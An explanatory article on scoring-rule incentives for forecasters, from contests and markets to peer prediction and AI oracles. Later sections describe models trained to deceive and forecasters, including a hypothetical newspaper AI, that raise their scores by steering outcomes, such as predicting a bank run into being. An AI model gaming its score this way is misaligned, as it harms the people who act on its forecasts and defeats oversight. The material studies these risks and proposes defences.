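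Without a lottery, a rule for a yes-or-no event that is proper at every level of risk aversion can reveal to the principal at most which outcome the forecaster thinks more likely. Liu and Saona prove that such a rule either pays the same whatever the report, or pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a fixed lower amount if it doesn't. (Reports of exactly 0 or 1 allow a little more freedom.)

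The proof starts with an extremely risk-averse forecaster, who looks only at the worse of her two possible payments. She would always pick the report whose worse payment is highest, so all reports must have the same worse payment, L. Two reports that both pay L on failure must also pay the same on success, or everyone would choose the one that pays more. That leaves at most two contracts, one paying L on failure and the other paying L on success. If there are two, forecasters must switch between them at a belief of one half, and they do so at every level of risk aversion only if both contracts have the same higher payment.

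### Outside stakes

Suppose the forecaster owns a business that earns more if it rains. Her report doesn't affect this extra income, so if she is risk-neutral she still reports her belief.

If she is risk-averse, she would like some extra money on dry days, and she can get it by understating the chance of rain. Suppose the forecaster with exponential utility and αb = 1 believes the chance of rain is 0.5, and let b be $100. With no stake she reports 0.5, but if rain would bring her $220, she reports 0.25. A similar forecaster with no stake and a belief of 0.1 would also report 0.25, so the principal can't tell the two apart. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, cites Kadane and Winkler's general result that choices depend on both beliefs and utilities, so they reveal beliefs only if the principal knows something more about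 one or the other.

Paying in lottery tickets makes the hedging worse. A cash prize would be worth about nine times as much to this forecaster on a dry day as on a wet one, so she would report a 0.1 chance of rain. Experimenters face the same problem when subjects play a game for money and also forecast their opponent's move. The experimenters can toss a coin to decide whether to pay for the game or for the forecast, so that subjects can't use one payment to insure the other. A weather service can't control a forecaster's business in this way, so it has to find out about her stake or hire someone without one.

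### Contests

Many forecasting contests rank people by a proper score but reward only the top places. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability 0.6 and her only rival reports 0.6. If she also reports 0.6, they tie and she has a 0.5 chance of winning the prize. If she reports 0.61, she wins whenever it rains, so she thinks her chance of winning is 0.6.

With more rivals, an honest forecaster may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.5. Alice reports 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice's forecast is the most accurate, but Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. She would have a better chance if she reported 0 or 1. Real contestants think this way too. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*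 (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on college basketball run by the data-science company Kaggle. He modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games, then looked for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element makes honesty strictly best, whatever score it uses. Once the rivals' reports are fixed, a report matters only through the set of outcomes in which it wins. There are finitely many such sets but infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports win in exactly the same outcomes. A forecaster who believes one of these reports is just as likely to win by submitting another.

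Their solution is a lottery called ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting). For a single event and n forecasters, it has three steps.

1. Score every report with a proper rule that lies between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (r − x)².
2. Start each forecaster with a chance of 1/n, and add 1/n times the difference between her score and the average of the others' scores.
3. Draw one winner with these chances, which are never negative and always sum to one.

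Under ELF, a forecaster's chance of winning rises with her own proper score, because she can't affect her rivals' scores. If she believes 0.8 and her only rival reports 0.9, her chance of winning is 0.505 if she is honest and 0.494 if she reports 0.95. In an ordinary contest, the same two reports would give her chances of 0.2 and 0.8. Risk aversion doesn't change her best report under ELF, because she either wins the prize or doesn't.

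But accuracy counts for little in a single lottery, where none of the n forecasters can have more than a 2/n chance of winning. With many events, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Witkowski and colleagues show that honesty remains optimal if forecasters don't treat one event as evidence about another. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches one.

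That can take a very long time. Suppose one forecaster is perfect and the other n − 1 are always certain and always wrong. The perfect one wins each lottery with probability only 2/n, against slightly less than 1/n for each of the others, and with so many rivals, one is likely to do well by chance. Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of events needed grows as n log n. They propose choosing forecaster i with probability proportional to exp(η × her total score), a method known as multiplicative weights. If η is small, her chance of winning is almost linear in her score on any one event, so she has little reason to exaggerate. For any report more than 4η from her belief, there is another report that gives her a better chance of winning whatever her rivals do.

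The Kaggle contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. The last column of the table applies Frongillo and colleagues' bounds to a contest with that many forecasters. It gives a number of events that is enough to ensure, with 95 percent probability, that the winner's mean squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

| How the contest picks a winner | Are reports honest? | Events needed grow as | Enough for 442 forecasters |
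|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | Not in general; the bound assumes they are | log n | about 1,800 |
| One lottery per event | Yes | n log n | about 2.3 million |
| Multiplicative weights | Within 0.01 of the belief | log n | about 196,000 |

These are worst-case guarantees, and real contests may need far fewer events. Still, Kaggle had enough events to meet the guarantee only for the rule that gives forecasters an incentive to game it. The number of events required by multiplicative weights grows at the same rate as in the honest case, but with a constant about a hundred times larger.

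### Markets

Paying every forecaster a separate score gets expensive, and it leaves the principal with many forecasts to combine. Hanson's market scoring rule keeps one shared forecast that anyone may change. A trader who changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. These payments add up to the score of the last forecast minus the score of the first, so the principal's cost doesn't depend on how many people trade.

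With the log score, this is equivalent to a market maker that sells contracts paying $1 if a given outcome occurs. If traders hold zⱼ contracts on outcome j, the total they have paid is given by the cost function

C(z) = b ln Σ exp(zⱼ/b),

up to a constant, and the price of contract i is exp(zᵢ/b) / Σ exp(zⱼ/b). A trader pays the difference in C before and after her purchase. With n outcomes and equal starting prices, the sponsor loses at most b ln n, which happens when traders push the price of the true outcome to 1. A larger b means a larger possible loss, but also prices that move less with each trade. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, call the choice of b more art than science.

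Let b be 100 and suppose a trader believes that an event priced at 0.5 has probability 0.8. To move the price to 0.8, she buys about 138.6 contracts for $91.6. She gains $47.0 if the event happens and loses $91.6 if it doesn't, so she expects to gain about $19.3. The sponsor can lose at most 100 ln 2, or $69.3. This subsidy gives rational traders a reason to take part. In an unsubsidised market, one trader's gain is another's loss, and anyone willing to take the other side of a trade may know something she doesn't.

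A risk-neutral trader who trades only once faces an ordinary proper score, so she moves the price to her belief. If she can trade again, she may do better by bluffing. Suppose she believes the probability is 0.8 but first moves the price from 0.5 to 0.2, at an expected loss of $63.9. If nobody else trades, she can then move it to 0.8 and expect to gain $83.2, which leaves her with the same $19.3 as honesty. If another trader treats her first move as information and pushes the price down to 0.1, she can expect to gain $136.3 by moving it to 0.8, for a net gain of $72.4. But if someone else corrects the price before she does, she is left with the loss.

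Whether a trader can gain by bluffing depends on how the traders' signals are related. Chen and Pennock describe a model in which traders take turns in a fixed order. If their signals are independent given the outcome, like separate noisy readings of one thermometer, the only equilibrium is for everyone to reveal her information at the first opportunity. If the signals are instead unconditionally independent, as when each trader knows a different part of what determines the outcome, revealing information immediately is not an equilibrium.

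The largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, don't use Hanson's market maker. They match buyers with sellers, and accuracy no longer turns into profit automatically. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, cite a leaderboard on which every AI agent lost money trading, although several beat the market on proper scores. They show that the bet has to suit the score. If the price is c, the forecast p and the true probability t, buying 2(p − c) contracts (or selling, if this is negative) gives an expected profit, before trading costs, of

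2(p − c)(t − c) = (t − c)² − (t − p)² + (p − c)².

The first two terms are the forecast's advantage over the price under the Brier score, and the third is never negative. A forecaster who is more accurate than the market therefore makes money if trading costs are low. A less accurate forecaster can also make money. With p = 0.9, c = 0.5 and t = 0.6, the price is closer to t than the forecast is, but the expected profit is still 0.08. Trading profits are therefore a poor substitute for scores as a measure of accuracy.

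### When no outcome arrives

Some questions, such as whether a film is good, have no outcome that a principal can check. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed scoring each person against another person's report in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004, final version 2005). In this method, called peer prediction, a rater says only whether her experience was good or bad. From her report, the principal calculates the probability that another rater will report a good experience, then uses a proper scoring rule to score that probability against the other rater's actual report.

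Suppose a product is good or bad with equal chances, and each rater's experience matches its quality with probability 0.8. A rater who had a good experience should give probability 0.68 to another rater's reporting one, and a rater who had a bad experience should give 0.32. Score each rater by the quadratic rule 1 − (r − x)², where r is the probability implied by the rater's own report and x is 1 if the other rater reports a good experience and 0 otherwise. If the others are honest, a rater expects 0.782 from an honest report and 0.653 from a false one, so honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium.

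Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If everyone always says "good", each report implies a forecast of 0.68 that another rater will say "good", which is now certain, and everyone scores 0.898. A rater who said "bad" instead would score 0.538. The raters earn more by ignoring the product than by reviewing it honestly. According to Chen and Pennock, Jurca and Faltings later designed payments that use several other raters' reports and leave honesty as the only equilibrium. Like the original method, these payments require the principal to know how likely each combination of experiences is.

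*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec 2004) introduced a scoring method that doesn't require that knowledge. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how the group will answer. Her answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share. If 30 percent say yes and the average prediction was 20 percent, "yes" earns ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Her prediction earns a log score against the actual distribution of answers.

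The method relies on respondents treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who likes an obscure film has reason to think more people like it than others suppose, even if she knows she is in the minority. So she expects her honest answer to be the surprisingly common one. But this method too has an uninformative equilibrium. If everyone answers by tossing a coin and predicts an even split, both answers earn ln 1 = 0, and no one gains by switching to her real opinion.

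*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested peer prediction on language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in log probability. An answer that carries no information leaves the estimate unchanged and scores zero, so a model no longer benefits from always saying "good". If all the models have the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher score.

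In the main experiment, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 fields, and the training did not use the correct answers. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, the training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly. In a separate test of detecting deceptive answers, direct judges did worse than random guessing against models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

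These models were following instructions to deceive or had been trained on deceptive answers; they had not worked out together how to beat the score. The theorem covers the case where one model departs from honesty while the rest stay honest, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. Shared errors are also a problem, especially among copies of one model. If the copies tend to make the same mistake, an answer containing it helps predict the others' answers and so scores well.

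## When the forecast changes the outcome

Many forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, change the outcomes they describe because people act on them. A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers onto other roads, and a forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on it. In such cases, a forecaster can raise her expected score by being accurate or by influencing events so that the outcome is easier to predict.

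### Forecasts that guide a choice

In 2010 Othman and Sandholm studied a principal who asks an expert how each possible action would turn out and then takes the one that looks best. The principal can score only the forecast for the action she takes, because she never sees how the others would have turned out. Suppose action A would succeed with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25. If the expert reports honestly, the principal takes A, and the expert's expected Brier score is −0.25, taking the score as minus the squared error in the probability of success. If the expert instead reports 0.2 for A and the true 0.25 for B, the principal takes B, the false forecast for A is never scored, and the expected score rises to about −0.19.

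Othman and Sandholm proved that if the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric score (one that treats all outcomes alike) can rule this out, but an asymmetric score can. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) describes one that Othman and Sandholm found, which gives the expert 2p − p² if the chosen action succeeds and −p² if it fails. This is the Brier score plus one point for success, the same formula as the RLCR reward for language models, and it works for the same reason. An honest expert's expected score is p², which is 0.25 for A and 0.0625 for B, so she does best when the principal takes the better action. She still has no strict reason to be honest about B, since any forecast below 0.5 for B leaves her score unchanged. No score can give her one while the principal's choice is deterministic.

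Chen and Kash show that a strictly proper score exists if the principal gives every action some chance of being taken. Suppose she takes the action with the higher forecast 99 percent of the time and the other action 1 percent of the time, and divides the score by the probability of the action she took. Both forecasts then get full weight in the expert's expected score, however rarely the principal takes the worse action. Reporting 0.2 for A lowers the expert's expected score by 0.09, the squared error, and the expert gains nothing by steering the decision. But the principal must actually take the worse action sometimes, and must know exactly how likely she was to do so. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random, and that in machine learning very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data.

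Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020 that the principal pay the expert in proportion to the principal's utility from the result, so that the expert gains by recommending the best action. But the principal then has to write down her utility function, which is often hard, and Hudson adds that the method can fail if an outcome changes what she wants. The expert also has no incentive to report accurate probabilities. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, and A is the better action, forecasts of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B pay the same as the true probabilities. Boeken and colleagues fix this last problem for a principal who knows that the actions' expected utilities differ by more than some amount Δ. She can add a strictly proper score worth at most Δ, which is too little to make the expert recommend a worse action but enough to make the expert honest about the recommended one.

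The problem is harder with several experts. In a decision market, which Hanson proposed, traders bet on how each action would turn out, and the principal chooses an action based on the final prices. Hanson's market scoring rule sets the payments, but a trade counts only if the principal takes the action it concerns. Chen and Kash give an example that uses the 2p − p² score. The prices are 0.8 for A and 0.3 for B, and the last trader believes the correct values are 0.8 and 0.75. Correcting B's price to 0.75 earns her nothing, because the principal still takes A. If she raises it to 0.81, the principal takes B, and she expects to gain (0.75 − 0.3)² − (0.81 − 0.75)², or about 0.20. (Chen and Kash print 0.15, but their formula gives 0.20.) A later trader with the same beliefs gains nothing by correcting B's price, so it can stay wrong.

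### When announcing a probability changes it

Sometimes the principal can't list the actions, as when thousands of depositors read a forecast about their bank. Let f(p) be the probability of the event after the forecaster announces p. An honest forecast is a fixed point, a p for which f(p) = p.

Let f(p) be the probability of the outcome when the published forecast is p. A forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p, but there may be no such p. Boeken and colleagues imagine officials who order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of an epidemic wave is above one half. If distancing always prevents the wave, and the wave always comes without it, then f(p) is 0 when p is above one half and 1 otherwise, so no forecast equals the probability it produces. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists, but there can be several.

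Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether proper scores lead forecasters to fixed points. Take two outcomes, and let g be the slope of the expected score function G. By the tangent formula, a forecaster who announces p expects

G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p).

The derivative of this with respect to p is

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p),

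and setting it to zero gives

f(p) − p = −g(p)f′(p)/g′(p).

The error is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no effect (f′ = 0) or G is flat at that point (g = 0). For the Brier score, G is flat only at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f comes from a smooth random family, the best report has zero probability of being a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1.

Suppose f(p) = 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.6), so that raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the true probability by three. The only fixed point is 0.6, so that is the honest report. Under the rain contract, where g(p) = 2p − 1 and g′(p) = 2, the best report is 0.675, which makes the true probability 0.6225. Compared with reporting 0.6, the forecaster loses 0.0028 through inaccuracy but gains 0.0050 because the event is easier to predict. If forecasts are self-defeating, with f(p) = 0.6 − 0.3(p − 0.6), her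 best report is about 0.58, which raises the true probability to about 0.61. In both cases she moves the true probability away from one half, because G is lowest there and rises towards 0 and 1.

A stronger public reaction can make this dangerous. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run, with

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the rain contract, the best report is that a run is certain. This makes a run 94.6 percent likely and pays 0.946 on average. The best reassuring report, about 0.03, would hold the chance of a run near 8 percent but pays only 0.922.

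### How large the error can be

For the Brier score, the error is at most half of f′, so if f′ is 0.3, the report is within 0.15 of the truth. For other scores, Oesterheld and colleagues bound the error by the steepest slope of f times the steepest slope of G, divided by the smallest curvature of G.

With two outcomes, the principal can make the error as small as she likes by choosing a G whose slope is small compared with its curvature at every point. If g(p) = e^(Kp), then g/g′ is 1/K and the error is f′/K, so K = 30 reduces it to 0.01 when f′ is 0.3. However, the penalty for a small misreport is proportional to g′, which for K = 30 is about 150 times larger at 2/3 than at 1/2, and over three million times larger at 0.75 than at 0.25. A model trained on this score might forecast well at high probabilities but badly at low ones. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such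 small errors has a similar imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The exponential score also rewards the forecaster for choosing the highest of several fixed points, so in the bank example the forecaster does best with a nearly accurate forecast of a run that the forecast itself helped to cause.

With three or more outcomes, no proper score makes the error arbitrarily small. Even when forecasts influence the outcome only weakly, the smallest error any score can guarantee is roughly proportional to the strength of that influence.

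Oesterheld and colleagues also generated 1,000 random linear reactions to forecasts of five outcomes, and found the best report under the quadratic score for 948 of them (the other runs took too long). On average, the straight-line distance from the reported probabilities was 0.100 to the resulting probabilities and 0.152 to the fixed point. These results show that large errors are easy to produce, but not how common they are in practice, because the reactions were random matrices rather than estimates of how people respond.

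Asking for a separate forecast under each action doesn't solve the problem in general, even when the result of each action is independent of the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the choice of action can depend on the forecasts in any way, only trivial ordinary scores, such as a constant, always make a correct forecast optimal. In their proof, a principal picks a hard-to-predict action after a correct forecast and an easy-to-predict one after some false forecast, so the false forecast scores better.

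Their repair takes away the reward for predictability. As with the rain contract, the expected Brier loss has two parts, (p − q)² and q(1 − q), where q is now the true probability. Steering pays only because it lowers the second part, so the principal estimates that part and subtracts it. If she observes n outcomes of the same action under the same forecast, and the event happens in a share s of them, she charges the forecaster

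(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1),

which equals (p − q)² on average. She needs at least two outcomes, so the method suits a treatment that many patients receive but not an election. In the example with actions A and B, honesty and steering now both cost zero on average. The expert gains nothing by lying about A, but she loses nothing either.

### Which training creates the incentive

A trained model doesn't necessarily maximise its expected score in this way. The derivative above has two terms. The first, g′(p)(f(p) − p), pushes the forecast towards the true probability, and the second, g(p)f′(p), rewards influence over the outcome. Ordinary supervised training treats the outcome as fixed when adjusting the forecast, so only the first term operates, even if the model's published forecasts affected the outcomes. Reinforcement learning tries different forecasts and makes those that score well more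 likely, whatever the reason for their score, so both terms operate. With f(p) = 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.6) and the Brier score, supervised training leads to a forecast of 0.6 and reinforcement learning to 0.675.

The second term is zero if the model can't affect the outcomes during training. That covers next-token prediction on existing text and reinforcement learning, such as RLCR, on questions with a fixed answer key. The risk comes from rewarding a model for live forecasts that people act on.

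Hudson describes other ways a model might start to seek influence. It might learn to search through possible answers and choose the one with the highest expected score. Developers or markets might keep whichever models score best on live questions. This would select for influence even if each model was trained by supervised learning. A model trained only on past events might also learn to pursue a high score, then influence events to get one once it can. These are possibilities, not findings about existing forecasting systems.

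### Proposals for AI oracles

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed in 2017 to use a random device to hide some of an oracle's answers from everyone, and to score only those answers once the outcome is known. A hidden answer can't affect the outcome, so the original theorem applies, as long as the device works and the oracle pursues nothing except its score. The oracle then does best by stating how likely the event is if nobody reads its answer.

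Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the probability an event would have if nobody read the forecast is the wrong one for anyone who does read it. In his example, a founder asks an oracle whether her startup will succeed, and her investors will also see the answer. The chance of success is 0.4 if nobody reads the answer. If the oracle announces 0.4, the founder and investors are discouraged, and the chance falls to about 0.31.

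Another proposal is to train the oracle on answers that people do read, but to ignore the answers' effect on the outcome when updating the oracle. With a stop-gradient, the software treats f(p) as a constant when it computes the derivative, which removes the term that rewards influence. Training can then settle only at a fixed point. Repeated retraining also leads to a fixed point under suitable conditions, because each new model fits the outcomes that followed the previous model's forecasts. In the example with f(p) = 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.6), a first forecast of 0.9 leads to 0.69, then 0.627, then 0.608, approaching 0.6.

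This makes the oracle honest but leaves the choice among fixed points to chance. In the bank example, retraining ends at a 0.1 chance of a run if the starting forecast is below 0.6, and at 0.9 if it is above. Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in this because the oracle isn't choosing a fixed point to serve a goal, but the depositors may still end up with the 0.9 chance of a run.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a range instead of a single probability. The range must be self-consistent, meaning that whichever part of it readers adopt and act on, the resulting probability still lies inside it. He proves that a smallest self-consistent range exists. It runs from the probability if the oracle gives no answer to the fixed point that repeated announcements would reach, provided that the public's reaction rises smoothly with the forecast and that the reaction to a range lies between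 the lowest and highest reactions to the single numbers in it. For the startup, this range is 0.1 to 0.4, although 0.9 is also a fixed point. A version that includes every fixed point gives 0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to be of much use to the founder.

### Setting two predictors against each other

For forecasts that guide a choice, Hudson proposes scoring two predictors against each other. Each receives its own score minus the other's, and the principal takes the action with the most favourable forecast from either predictor. Moving the principal to a more predictable action then raises both predictors' own scores equally, so neither gains from it.

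Suppose both predictors report 0.2 for A, so that the principal takes B. Their scores are equal, so each nets zero. If one switches to the honest 0.5, the principal takes A and the honest predictor beats its rival by 0.09, so joint lying is not an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the principal takes her best action and both predictors are honest about it. He also proves that among symmetric scores only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The principal doesn't have to specify her utility function in the score or take bad actions at random, but she has to describe the actions in enough detail, because a forecast for "lunch at this restaurant" can still influence what she orders there.

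The theorem assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, a predictor can again gain by misreporting, as in the decision market. Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.45, but the second predictor believes B's chance is 0.1. If both report their beliefs, the principal takes A and each predictor nets zero. If the first predictor instead reports 0.51 for B, the principal takes B, the worse action, and the first predictor's expected gain is 0.35² − 0.06², or about 0.12.

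Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. He deliberately let the training gradient run through the forecast's effect on the principal's choice. Under ordinary training, the model became more accurate about the actions the principal took, but its accuracy across all actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the principal's utility levelled off. Under zero-sum training, accuracy and utility kept rising. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in a model that had already learned it, and worked faster than a stop-gradient when the two competing forecasts differed. But both forecasts came from the same model, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, so the experiment provides little evidence about rivals with very different knowledge.

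### Training without regard to consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea behind stop-gradients to the whole training process. In consequence-invariant training, the model learns from a fixed set of data, and developers may not adjust the model or choose between saved versions of it according to what its released answers cause. The model still learns to forecast the effects of its own answers. It estimates how probable an event would be if the system announced q, and a separate program looks for a q that matches the estimate. If several match, the program chooses by written criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. Heitzig proposes his smallest range as a rule for this choice.

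Formally, the training process must be symmetric, behaving the same way if we swap future events that the starting assumptions treat as equally likely. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves one step left or right at a time, and moves right more often when the predictor forecasts that it will. A predictor with mirror symmetry can't steer the number towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer it towards −5 in the same way. It can still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

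Bengio and colleagues then bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two factors. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, counted over the random starting distribution. The second is the maximum multiple by which training can increase that share. They argue that the first is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that the second is modest because nothing in training rewards those errors. They support both claims with plausibility arguments rather than measurements, and they concede that the symmetry is hard to verify from a model's behaviour.

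The restriction also applies only within a single training run. Developers may add the observed effects of released answers to the data for a later model. If they also keep whichever models forecast best on live questions, they bring back the selection for influence that the restriction prevents within each run.
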